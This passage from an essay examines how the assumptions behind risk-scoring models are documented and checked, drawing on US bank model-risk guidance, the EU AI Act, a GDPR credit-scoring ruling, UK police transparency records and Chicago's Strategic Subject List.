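The test has to cover effects on individuals as well as on averages. If one file in a hundred contains an arrest that belongs to somebody else, the 55% will hardly change. But correcting such a file can move a person with 4 points out of the high-risk category. The documentation should therefore include the assumption that arrests are in the right file, even though the remedy is to let people check their own inputs.

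Sometimes nobody knows how much the estimate would change if an assumption were false. The model's makers may not know, for example, how many of the people they scored have since left the county, whose police would not record an arrest made elsewhere. It would be safer to include such an assumption until someone has a rough figure, because otherwise the assumptions people know least about would be the easiest to leave out.

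What to include also depends on how the model will be used. Egbert and Krasmann argue that police who only want to deter burglars don't need to know why burglaries repeat. Patrols can respond to the pattern whether boost or flag explains it. A department that sends an extra patrol for a week could reasonably leave this question out of its record. The department would need to include it when deciding whether to spend the money on better locks, because locks would do more good on a street whose houses are easy to break into.

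## What law and supervisors already require

In 2011, American bank supervisors began asking lenders for much of what an assumption record contains. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to value investments and to work out how much capital they need. A false assumption in one of these models can cost a bank a lot of money, so supervisors wanted banks to know what they were assuming.

### The bank guidance of 2011

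The main document was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to bankers as SR 11-7. It was issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies told developers to document the "design, theory, and logic" behind a model, and generally to support them with published research and sound industry practice. Developers should also identify and justify any data proxies, and compare the model with alternative theories and approaches, a comparison the agencies called fundamental to sound modelling.

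If the invented scorecard were a bank's model, its makers would have had to justify counting arrests instead of offences. They would also have had a reason to compare the disposition theory with a rival, such as the policing theory. Supervision of bank models therefore goes further than datasheets, model cards and the other voluntary formats.

But a bank could follow this advice without explaining why people default. The agencies' definition of a model covers statistical, economic, financial and mathematical theories, so a bank might compare two statistical methods and stop there. It could also cite industry practice. For example, an old credit scorecard gave applicants fewer points after two years at an address than in their first month. If other lenders' scorecards had the same pattern, the lender could cite them without knowing the reason for the pattern.

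The agencies wanted banks to check models in three ways. Outcomes analysis compares a model's forecasts with what happened, and ongoing monitoring looks for changes in customers or markets that could make the model unreliable. In the third check, reviewers assess conceptual soundness, which means whether the model's design, theory and logic suit its purpose. They examine the evidence for the methods and variables, and work out how much the key assumptions affect the results. Only this check is likely to lead reviewers to consider uneven patrols, since the scorecard could pass an outcomes analysis despite them.

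The agencies' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. Reviewers shouldn't have a stake in the model's approval, and they need enough technical knowledge to find problems and enough influence to make the bank fix them. The agencies warned against relying on a model's users to challenge it, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A judge who already wants to detain someone has a similar reason not to question a high risk score.

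Banks were also supposed to investigate when staff often overrode a model, since frequent overrides can mean the model needs revision. A bank with an override rate as high as the one in Cook County's courts should have checked whether the tool or the staff was at fault.

A bank that bought a model from a vendor was supposed to get evidence of how the vendor had developed it and a clear statement of its assumptions and limitations, even if the vendor kept the code secret. The documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked and what its key assumptions were. The agencies listed developers, users, compliance staff and supervisors, but not borrowers, as the people whom good documentation serves.

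### What the 2026 replacement keeps and drops

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

The revised guidance keeps effective challenge and conceptual soundness. Reviewers should still assess and document key modelling choices, assumptions and the selection of data. The largest change for documentation is in how the guidance treats theory. The agencies now write that evaluating a model's theoretical construction "may be important for some models", while for others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical.

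Interpretability measures estimate how much each input contributed to a score, so they are procedural explanations. For some models, then, American bank supervisors now accept a procedural explanation instead of an evaluation of the theory. Berk would presumably approve, since a random forest may have no theory of default to evaluate. But for the old credit scorecard, an interpretability measure would only show that two years at an address lowers the score.

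Benchmarking can't reveal an assumption that a model shares with its benchmark. In 2011 the agencies warned that a good match with a benchmark could give a bank "a false degree of comfort", but the new text has no such warning.

The agencies also removed or weakened other parts of the old guidance. They no longer tell banks to justify data proxies. They no longer call comparing theories fundamental, though they say testing may include "a comparison of alternative assumptions and methodologies". The section on documentation is now two sentences long and no longer requires that people unfamiliar with a model be able to understand it from the documents. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies removed the discussion of overrides and put less emphasis on the independence of reviewers.

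The definition of a model has also narrowed to "complex" quantitative methods, and it now excludes simple arithmetic. A bank with a three-item scorecard could argue that adding up points is simple arithmetic, although the table that turns totals into rates comes from statistics. The assumptions of the models that are easiest to read might therefore get the least scrutiny.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may still need it if they rely heavily on complex models. The 2011 text had no such threshold, though it allowed small banks to do less. The agencies also exclude generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to work out suitable controls for these systems themselves.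 The guidance still covers other machine learning, such as a random forest that scores loan applicants.

The guidance isn't binding, and supervisors won't criticize a bank for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. According to Orrick, the banking industry had complained that the old guidance was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin on the change, also withdraws 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and mentions plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

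### Technical documentation under the EU AI Act

The European Union has moved towards compulsory documentation with its AI Act, which became law in 2024 and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act covers law enforcement tools that assess people, so SKALA, which forecasts burglaries by neighbourhood, may fall outside the high-risk list. The Act might not apply to the invented scorecard at all, because a program that only carries out rules written by people doesn't count as AI.

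The provider, usually the organisation that develops the system, must draw up technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise, and the key design choices. The provider must also give the reasons and assumptions behind those choices, including its assumptions about the people it intends the system to be used on.

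Article 10 requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and represent. A developer who explains only that arrests were the cheapest outcome to collect hasn't met this requirement, because the developer must also decide whether the arrests represent offending or only arrests.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, changes other parts of Article 10 but not this requirement. Under the amended Article 11, the technical documentation must demonstrate that the system meets all the requirements for high-risk systems, so it should include the assumptions about data.

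The Act requires less than a full assumption record, though. A provider could write "we assume that arrests represent offending equally well across the city" without naming a rival explanation or an observation that would count against that assumption. Article 10 does require providers to examine their data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This would cover a feedback loop between risk scores and police records.

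Checking for such biases often requires data on ethnicity or other sensitive facts, which EU privacy law normally restricts. The Omnibus lets providers of high-risk systems use such data when other data wouldn't be enough, but they must delete it after correcting the bias. It extends this permission to organisations that use the systems. A police force that met the conditions could therefore compare how well its arrest data reflect offending in different ethnic groups. Under the new article, however, the extension doesn't oblige anyone to check.

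The documentation is written for national authorities and for notified bodies, which are independent organisations that assess whether products meet EU rules. For most high-risk systems that aren't part of a regulated product, providers assess their own compliance, so nobody outside the company may ever read the documentation unless an authority asks for it. Organisations that use a system get instructions covering its accuracy and known limitations. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the Act gives them no right to see the documentation.

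Smaller companies can supply the documentation on a simplified form, which the European Commission has to produce. If the form leaves little room for "design choices", companies may describe their assumptions in only a sentence or two. This matters for risk models because a tool for a single court or police force may well come from a small developer.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which came into force that July, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Some systems that are on the market before the rules apply also get a grace period, so they may go longer without the paperwork.

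One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards to show companies how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Until those are ready, providers have little guidance on how much to write about an assumption.

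### What a refused customer can find out

People in the EU can already get an explanation of some automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. An Austrian case tested how much the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated the customer poorly. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't provided it.

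CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, describes what the Vienna court that had to enforce this finding thought the customer should receive. This included the formula, the value the company had assigned to the customer for each factor, and a list of other people's scores, calculated by the same rule, from the six months before and after the customer's own. But the court first asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR requires.

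The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over an algorithm isn't enough. CDBF adds that a detailed description of every stage of the process wouldn't be enough either.

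The Court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Glenn Rodríguez needed this kind of explanation to contest his COMPAS score. The Court also ruled that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, by contrast, let COMPAS's weights stay secret and required a warning to judges.

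The ruling concerns how a company used someone's personal data, and the Court did not ask for a theory of default. Suppose an applicant scored on the old credit scorecard had lived at an address for two years and missed the pass mark by 10 points. The lender could explain that it had counted the length of stay, and that a recent move would have added 12 points and changed the result. This appears to be the kind of explanation the Court had in mind, and the applicant can use it to correct a wrong date. But it includes no reason why settled people should be worse risks and no evidence that the pattern still holds.

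One could argue that "principles" should include such reasons. According to CDBF, the Court based the right to an explanation partly on the person's right to contest the decision, and a person can contest a decision by showing that it rests on a false assumption. A future court might accept this argument, but the one method the Court has recommended so far, comparing results under different data, doesn't require the lender to have any theory.

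The GDPR also doesn't apply when police and criminal courts process personal data to deal with crime. A separate EU directive covers that processing. So the 22-year-old with the 4 points couldn't rely on this right directly, even in Vienna.

### Public records of police tools in Britain

In November 2021 the British government launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template on which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. One part is a short description for the general public, and the other contains technical details. The completed reports are published on a government website.

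For *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency*, Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues interviewed ten people from police organisations and six from companies that work with the police. The interviews took place in February and March 2022, when filling in the template was voluntary. Most interviewees saw some benefit in the Standard. They hoped it would increase public trust and that police forces would learn from each other's tools.

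Some of them also feared that the public would misunderstand the figures, and one police interviewee remarked that an accuracy of 60% "doesn't sound very good at all". Another interviewee thought criminals could exploit a tool that predicts which cases are solvable, since it relies on only a few pieces of evidence that they could avoid leaving. There were also worries that suppliers might refuse to reveal trade secrets. Many were concerned about the work involved, though one person from a company argued that the police should be answering these questions anyway.

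The interviewees volunteered, so they may have been keener on transparency than most of their colleagues. They were also potential writers of the reports, not readers. Zilka and colleagues acknowledge both limits and planned a separate study of people affected by police tools. Those people might care less about how long a report takes to complete than about whether it explains why a past arrest counts against them.

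After the interviews and a series of pilots, the government added fields to the template on how well a model performs and on whether the data are complete, representative and clean. As with a datasheet, a police force could fill in all of these fields for the scorecard without mentioning patrols.

Some other governments have gone further. Zilka and colleagues report that Canada requires the release of source code for AI that the government owns, though code alone may not show what its makers assumed. Helsinki and Amsterdam have public registers that aim to document "the decisions and assumptions" behind an algorithm. These registers are meant to be closer to an assumption record, but their value depends on what officials write in them.

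British police also have a checklist called ALGO-CARE, published in 2018. The name stands for advisory, lawful, granularity, ownership, challengeable, accuracy, responsible and explainable. Marion Oswald, one of Zilka's co-authors, helped write the checklist, which grew out of work on a tool that Durham Constabulary used after an arrest to estimate the risk of reoffending.

The checklist does not directly address modelling assumptions. Some of its headings come close, since a police force that thinks hard about accuracy may ask what its data measure. But the force could also answer for the scorecard by giving the table of past rearrest rates for accuracy and the list of points for "explainable".

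### Who reads the record and what happens if it is wrong

The table compares the current bank guidance with the three European regimes.

| Regime | What someone must write | Who reads it | What follows if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance (2026) | Nothing compulsory, but banks should document design choices and assumptions | Bank staff and supervisors | No criticism for ignoring the guidance, but possible action over unsafe practices |
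| EU AI Act (from December 2027 for stand-alone systems) | Design choices, the reasons for them, and assumptions, including what the data measure | Authorities and, for some systems, notified bodies | Fines, or orders to correct or withdraw the system |
| Dun & Bradstreet ruling (2025) | How the company used the person's data to reach the result | The person affected | The person can contest the decision or go to an authority or court |
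| UK Standard (as of 2023) | Nothing compulsory, but the template covers a tool's purpose, data and performance | Anyone | No penalty, since taking part is voluntary |

The lack of penalties probably matters least for banks. A bank that lends on a false assumption loses its own money when borrowers default, so it has a reason to look for the error even without pressure from a supervisor. This incentive is weaker when the bank wrongly rejects good customers, because it never learns that they would have repaid. It is weaker still for a court or the company that sells it a risk tool. Neither loses anything if the tool overstates the risk from someone who has moved across town, even though that person may go to jail as a result.

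The AI Act's fines could make up for some of this. A company that gives authorities incorrect or misleading information on request can face a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a company can truthfully report a false assumption. If it writes that it assumes arrests reflect offending equally across a city, it has described its assumption correctly, even if the police patrol one district twice as heavily as another. An authority would have to test the assumption itself or use the Act's other requirements, such as those on bias. Each member state also decides how far the fines apply to public bodies, so a police force that builds its own tool might not be fined.

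Zilka and colleagues warn that compulsory forms can also backfire, because people who see no value in a form may write as little as they can. The 2011 bank guidance dealt with this by relying on reviewers with the knowledge to question what developers wrote and the authority to have a model changed. Neither the AI Act's self-assessment nor the British template guarantees such a reviewer.

The people with the strongest reason to dispute an assumption are the least likely to see it. A refused customer in Vienna can already find out how a different address history would have changed the result. From December 2027 at the earliest, the company's technical file should include its assumptions about what that history measures, but the customer will have no right to read the file.

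## How the documentation could be checked

A defendant or refused customer who managed to get a model's file would still have to find out whether it was correct. Chicago Police Department commanders had incorrect training material about their own model, the Strategic Subject List. The department used the list until 2019 to estimate who was likely to shoot someone or be shot. Everyone police had arrested in the previous four years got a score of up to 500.

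### Whether the document matches the model

The list began with the theory that the risk of gun violence spreads through social networks. It drew on research by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who had found that people connected to homicide victims were more likely to become victims themselves. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes Version 1.0 of the model, which had only two inputs. One was the number of homicide victims whom police had once arrested with the person. The other was the number whom police had once arrested with one of the person's co-arrestees. A document that stated the theory would have described the model well in 2013.

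To check such a document, a reviewer needs the model's inputs and scores for many people. The reviewer works out how much each input moves the score, then compares the result with the document.

Chicago's risk model soon departed from the theory behind it. By 2014, according to the research group Upturn, the model used arrests alongside people involved in violence as one factor among several, including age, weapons charges and gang affiliation. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that the only training material for commanders dated from Version 3. That material listed these arrests as an input, which was "already inaccurate" by Version 5.

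In 2017, after a legal dispute with the *Chicago Sun-Times*, the department published scores and inputs for 398,684 people, but not their names or the formula. Outside analysts then looked for the weights that best reproduced the scores. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) found that age mattered most, with the score falling about 40 points for every ten years. Being the victim of a shooting or assault raised the score a lot, while gang affiliation had almost no effect. Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, calculated that age accounted for roughly 89% of the variance in the scores, and concluded that the department had apparently dropped the network input. On this evidence, the scores mostly reflected the well-known finding that people commit less crime as they get older.

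South Side Weekly found a teenage boy in the published data with the maximum score of 500, which only 153 people had. He had four drug arrests and had recently been beaten up, but he had never been shot or arrested for violence. Another 240 people had similar records but lower scores. Miles Wernick, the engineering professor who designed the algorithm, looked the boy up in the full data and explained that a second step adjusts people's scores according to the scores of people arrested with them, and that a relatively high number of the boy's associates had been involved in shootings. The published data did not include this second step.

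Wernick's account is hard to reconcile with the Inspector General's list of inputs, which doesn't include associates. Both could be right if the department had dropped the old count of shared arrests but still adjusted the scores afterwards. The 89% doesn't show whether it did. If the scores had a standard deviation of 50 points (a variance of 2,500) and the adjustment added 100 points to 400 people out of 400,000, it would add only about 0.001 × 100² = 10 to the variance, or 0.4%. Yet those 400 could be most of the people police act on, since the department was singling out about 440 for visits.

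An analysis of published data can miss a step that greatly affects a few people. Rudin and colleagues had a similar difficulty with COMPAS's published formula because they lacked the answers to some of its questions. A reviewer with the full model could do better by changing one input at a time in individual cases. If the boy's score stayed at 500 after the reviewer removed his associates from the data, Wernick's explanation would be wrong.

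Even a perfect match between a model and its theory wouldn't show that the theory is true. Version 1.0 matched its theory closely, but Saunders and colleagues say they did not evaluate whether the model was valid.

### Whether the claims are true

The assumption record for the invented scorecard includes the claim that prior arrests measure offending equally well across town. Tests of construct validity are one way to check this claim. A researcher predicts what patterns the arrest data should show if arrests do measure offending, then checks whether those patterns appear.

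A test of convergent validity checks whether arrests agree with other measures of offending, such as what people admit in a confidential survey. A test of discriminant validity checks that arrests don't vary with other things, such as the number of patrols, among people who offend equally. The second test is more useful here. People who offend more may well have more arrests within every district, so arrests would agree fairly well with the survey even if the same offending led to far more arrests in some districts than in others.

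Suppose police patrol one district lightly and another heavily. Researchers survey people in both, with permission to look up their police records, and pick out 100 people in each district who report having committed about ten offences. The disposition theory, in its pure form, predicts that both groups have the same average number of prior arrests. The policing theory predicts more in the heavily policed district. The researchers find an average of one prior arrest in the lightly policed district and two in the other. On the scorecard, that extra arrest is enough to move a person like the 22-year-old from moderate to high risk.

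Chance is an unlikely explanation with groups this large. If the number of arrests has a standard deviation of 1.0 in one group and 1.4 in the other, the margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √((1.0² + 1.4²) ÷ 100) = 0.34

With ten people in each group it would be about 1.1, and the survey could not rule out that the districts are the same.

A defender of the disposition theory has a better reply, which is that people in the heavily policed district may be less willing to admit things to a stranger with a questionnaire. If they report only half of what they have done, the same results fit the claim that arrests measure offending well:

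| Explanation | True offences, light and heavy policing | Chance of arrest per offence | Average prior arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven policing | 10 and 10 | 10% and 20% | 1 and 2 |
| Uneven honesty | 10 and 20 | 10% and 10% | 1 and 2 |

The researchers can test this too, by asking people how many times police have arrested them and comparing the answers with the records. If people in both districts admit to about 80% of their recorded arrests, uneven honesty becomes less plausible. It would still be possible, because people might admit to arrests that are already on file but hide their other offences. The survey only tests whether arrests are a fair measure of offending, which is the only claim in the record. It can't show why anyone offends.

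Chicago's network theory needs the same check. According to figures in Saunders and colleagues, only about 2% of people with arrest records had a link to an earlier homicide victim. Among the city's homicide victims in the year from March 2013, 16% had such a link, or about one in five of those with a criminal history. The difference fits the theory, but it might instead reflect shared danger, because people whom police arrest together tend to be of similar age and to spend time on the same streets. This is the boost and flag problem again, applied to people instead of houses. If risk spreads from one person to another, a person's chance of being shot should rise after an associate's death, whereas under shared danger it should have been high already.

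The list was also based on the assumption that telling district commanders who was at risk would help prevent shootings. Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 people on the first list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. Some officers may have used the list to find suspects. If so, counting those arrests as correct predictions in a later accuracy test would have made the list look more accurate than it was.

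Police hadn't made much attempt at prevention either. The researchers watched commanders give 48 presentations at management meetings, and in more than two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. The result is therefore evidence against what Chicago did with the predictions, but much weaker evidence about whether a serious programme of help would have worked.

### Whether the assumption changes the result

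A false assumption can be harmless. Developers can check by rerunning the model with a different assumption and counting how many people change risk category. If the scorecard's makers believed the survey, they might give half a point per arrest in the heavily policed district. The 22-year-old, who lives there, would then have 3 points instead of 4 and drop from high risk to moderate. The assumption matters a great deal if 300 of the 1,000 people the court scored last year would also change category, but hardly at all if only two would.

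Developers have to simulate a change that hasn't happened yet, as Chapman and colleagues did when they varied how strongly patrols raise recorded crime. The results depend on the numbers that go into the simulation, so readers should be able to see those numbers and where they came from.

Changing one assumption at a time can miss combinations that matter. Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, avoids this by fitting the model under every defensible combination of choices. The scorecard's makers could count arrests or convictions, follow people for one, two or three years, keep or drop people who left the county, and set the threshold for high risk at 40% or 50%. This makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions. If the 22-year-old is high risk in 23 of them, these choices hardly affect the result. But if they are high risk in exactly the 12 versions that count arrests, the decision to count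 arrests determines their category by itself.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, did this on a much larger scale, for models that predict whether low-income Americans have public health insurance. They listed nine design decisions with two to five options each, such as whether to leave out race and whether to group ages into bands. They fitted a model for each of the 61,440 combinations.

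They measured how unequally each model treated racial groups. For each group, they calculated the share of insured people the model correctly identified and the share of uninsured people it wrongly labelled as insured. They found the largest gap between any two groups on each share, and used the larger of the two gaps as the model's score. For example, if the model correctly identifies 80% of insured people in one group and only 50% in another, the gap on the first share is 0.3. A score of 0 means equal treatment, and 1 is the worst possible.

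The 61,440 fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1, and models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in fairness. The most influential decision was how to divide the data into a part for building the model and a part for testing it, which few developers would think to write down. This decision explained 37.5% of the variation in fairness, and its combination with the choice of cut-off explained another 31.3%.

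Simson and colleagues also evaluated each finished model in 28 ways, for example by comparing white people with everyone else combined or by using only data from Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations.

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem. The smallest racial group made up only 0.01% of the data, so a mistake about one or two people could produce an enormous gap. Simson and colleagues also included some options they strongly discourage, such as leaving small groups out of the evaluation. A multiverse analysis limited to choices a careful team would consider might show a much narrower range of results. I would still want to see that analysis before believing a single fairness figure in a model's documentation.

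The computation need not be prohibitive. Simson and colleagues got almost the same estimates of how important the main decisions were when they used a random 1% of their results, about 614 models.

A multiverse analysis covers only the choices someone listed. All 24 versions of the scorecard use police records, and a conviction usually begins with an arrest. If patrols are uneven, every version could put the 22-year-old in the high category for the same bad reason, and their agreement would look like robustness.

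### Whether outsiders can get the record

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman investigated what the public can learn about such models. They sent 42 public records requests to agencies in 23 states about six predictive programs, including PredPol, the Public Safety Assessment and tools for child welfare and for rating teachers. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how its developers had built it.

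Brauneis and Goodman found that agencies often had no useful records, because nobody had written them or because the agency had never asked its contractor for them. In other cases, contractors claimed trade secrets. When Chicago's police department told the Inspector General in August 2019 that it was going to shut its program down, it still hadn't received the model from the university that built it. Even if a court had ordered the department to hand over everything it had, the public would not have gotten the algorithm.

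Stricter disclosure laws might help less than expected. Selin and Butcher (2024) sent the same records request to 248 state agencies and found that the strictness of a state's law only partly explained how much the agencies disclosed. An agency's function, policy mission and leadership also mattered. *Is It Just Dumb Luck?*, a 2024 analysis of public records laws, reports that officials regularly use exemptions to withhold records about technologies such as licence plate readers, often citing law enforcement. Police risk models seem likely candidates for the same exemptions.

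A records request shows whether an agency will release a document, but the document may still be incomplete. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards from the site Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. They most often left the sections on environmental impact, evaluation and limitations empty, and an assumption about arrests would belong under limitations.

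The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which rates large AI companies on what they disclose about their main models, gave them an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The index had added new questions and companies, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. Both studies are about AI models in general, and neither measures whether developers' statements are true.

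### How documentation fails and what might help

A team can finish a model first and then find a theory and evidence to support it. Simson and colleagues took two models with fairness scores of 1, the worst possible, and 0.638, and got a perfect 0 for each by changing only the evaluation. A developer who chose the evaluation last could truthfully report the perfect score and leave out the other 27 results.

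The usual remedy is to register the theory and the planned tests in advance. The best-known evidence for this comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), which examined 55 large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other things also changed in those years, so registration may not explain the whole difference. Registration would also be harder to enforce for risk models, because developers usually work with old records and can look at them before they register anything. Publishing the results of all 28 evaluations would make selective reporting harder without requiring anyone to prove when they first saw the data.

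Some claims are too vague to be proven wrong. In 2016 Chicago's police chief attributed "much of the violence" to about 1,400 people. The New York Times found that the 1,400 people with the highest scores were involved in less than 20% of the city's gun violence that year. Whether this contradicts the chief depends on what "much" means. According to a local news report, the department had claimed that 1,500 people on the list were responsible for *most* gun violence, which the data clearly contradict.

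Claims in the documentation can be checked if they state a number and a date. For example, Wernick said that about a third of the 400 people with the highest scores would be involved in a shooting within 18 months. The New York Times found that over a third of those with a score of 500 had been involved in a shooting or murder in 2016, and thought this supported him. But the scores used records up to July 2016, and being shot raises a person's score, so some of these shootings had contributed to the scores they were supposed to confirm. The New York Times considered the effect small. A precise claim at least lets critics raise this problem. A proper test would count only shootings after the date of the score.

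Governments can address trade secrecy fairly directly by insisting on access before they sign a contract. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* proposes that agencies consider openness alongside price when they compare bids, and make data sharing a condition of the contract. The evidence so far comes from a handful of cases. Allegheny County commissioned its tool from university researchers and could release it. Chicago also went to a university, but its department didn't have the model years later, so agencies that hire academic developers evidently still have to ask for the files.

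Police may also have their own reasons for secrecy. A Chicago police official told South Side Weekly that gangs might use the model to identify vulnerable rivals. That risk could justify withholding some details from the public, but not from an independent reviewer.

That reviewer has to know something about crime and police records. Posadas concluded from the published Chicago data that more than a third of the people on the list had never been arrested, but the Inspector General, who had access to the department's systems, reports that an arrest was the only way to get a score. One possible explanation is that the inputs counted arrests only for certain offences, such as violence and drugs, so someone arrested only for shoplifting would have zeros throughout. One of the department's own district commanders was also mistaken, believing that about 95% of those with a score were gang members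 or associates, when 16.3% were recorded as confirmed members.

Developers may assume that someone else is doing the checking. *The Numbers Tell the Story* (Kim, 2019), an undergraduate thesis based on interviews with data scientists in Chicago, found that they trusted academic vetting and open-source code to catch bias, and considered police officers responsible for biased outcomes.

Bank supervisors recommend effective challenge by reviewers with both knowledge and influence. For risk models, this could mean a team of a statistician, a criminologist and someone who enters the police data. There is little direct evidence that such teams find more false assumptions, though Wernick needed only the full data and an understanding of the model to explain a score that had baffled everyone else. Reviewers also need to see the current version before it is replaced. When the RAND Corporation, where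 Saunders and colleagues worked, published its evaluation of Version 1, the Chicago police announced that they were already using Version 5. Neither RAND nor the department evaluated Versions 2 to 5.
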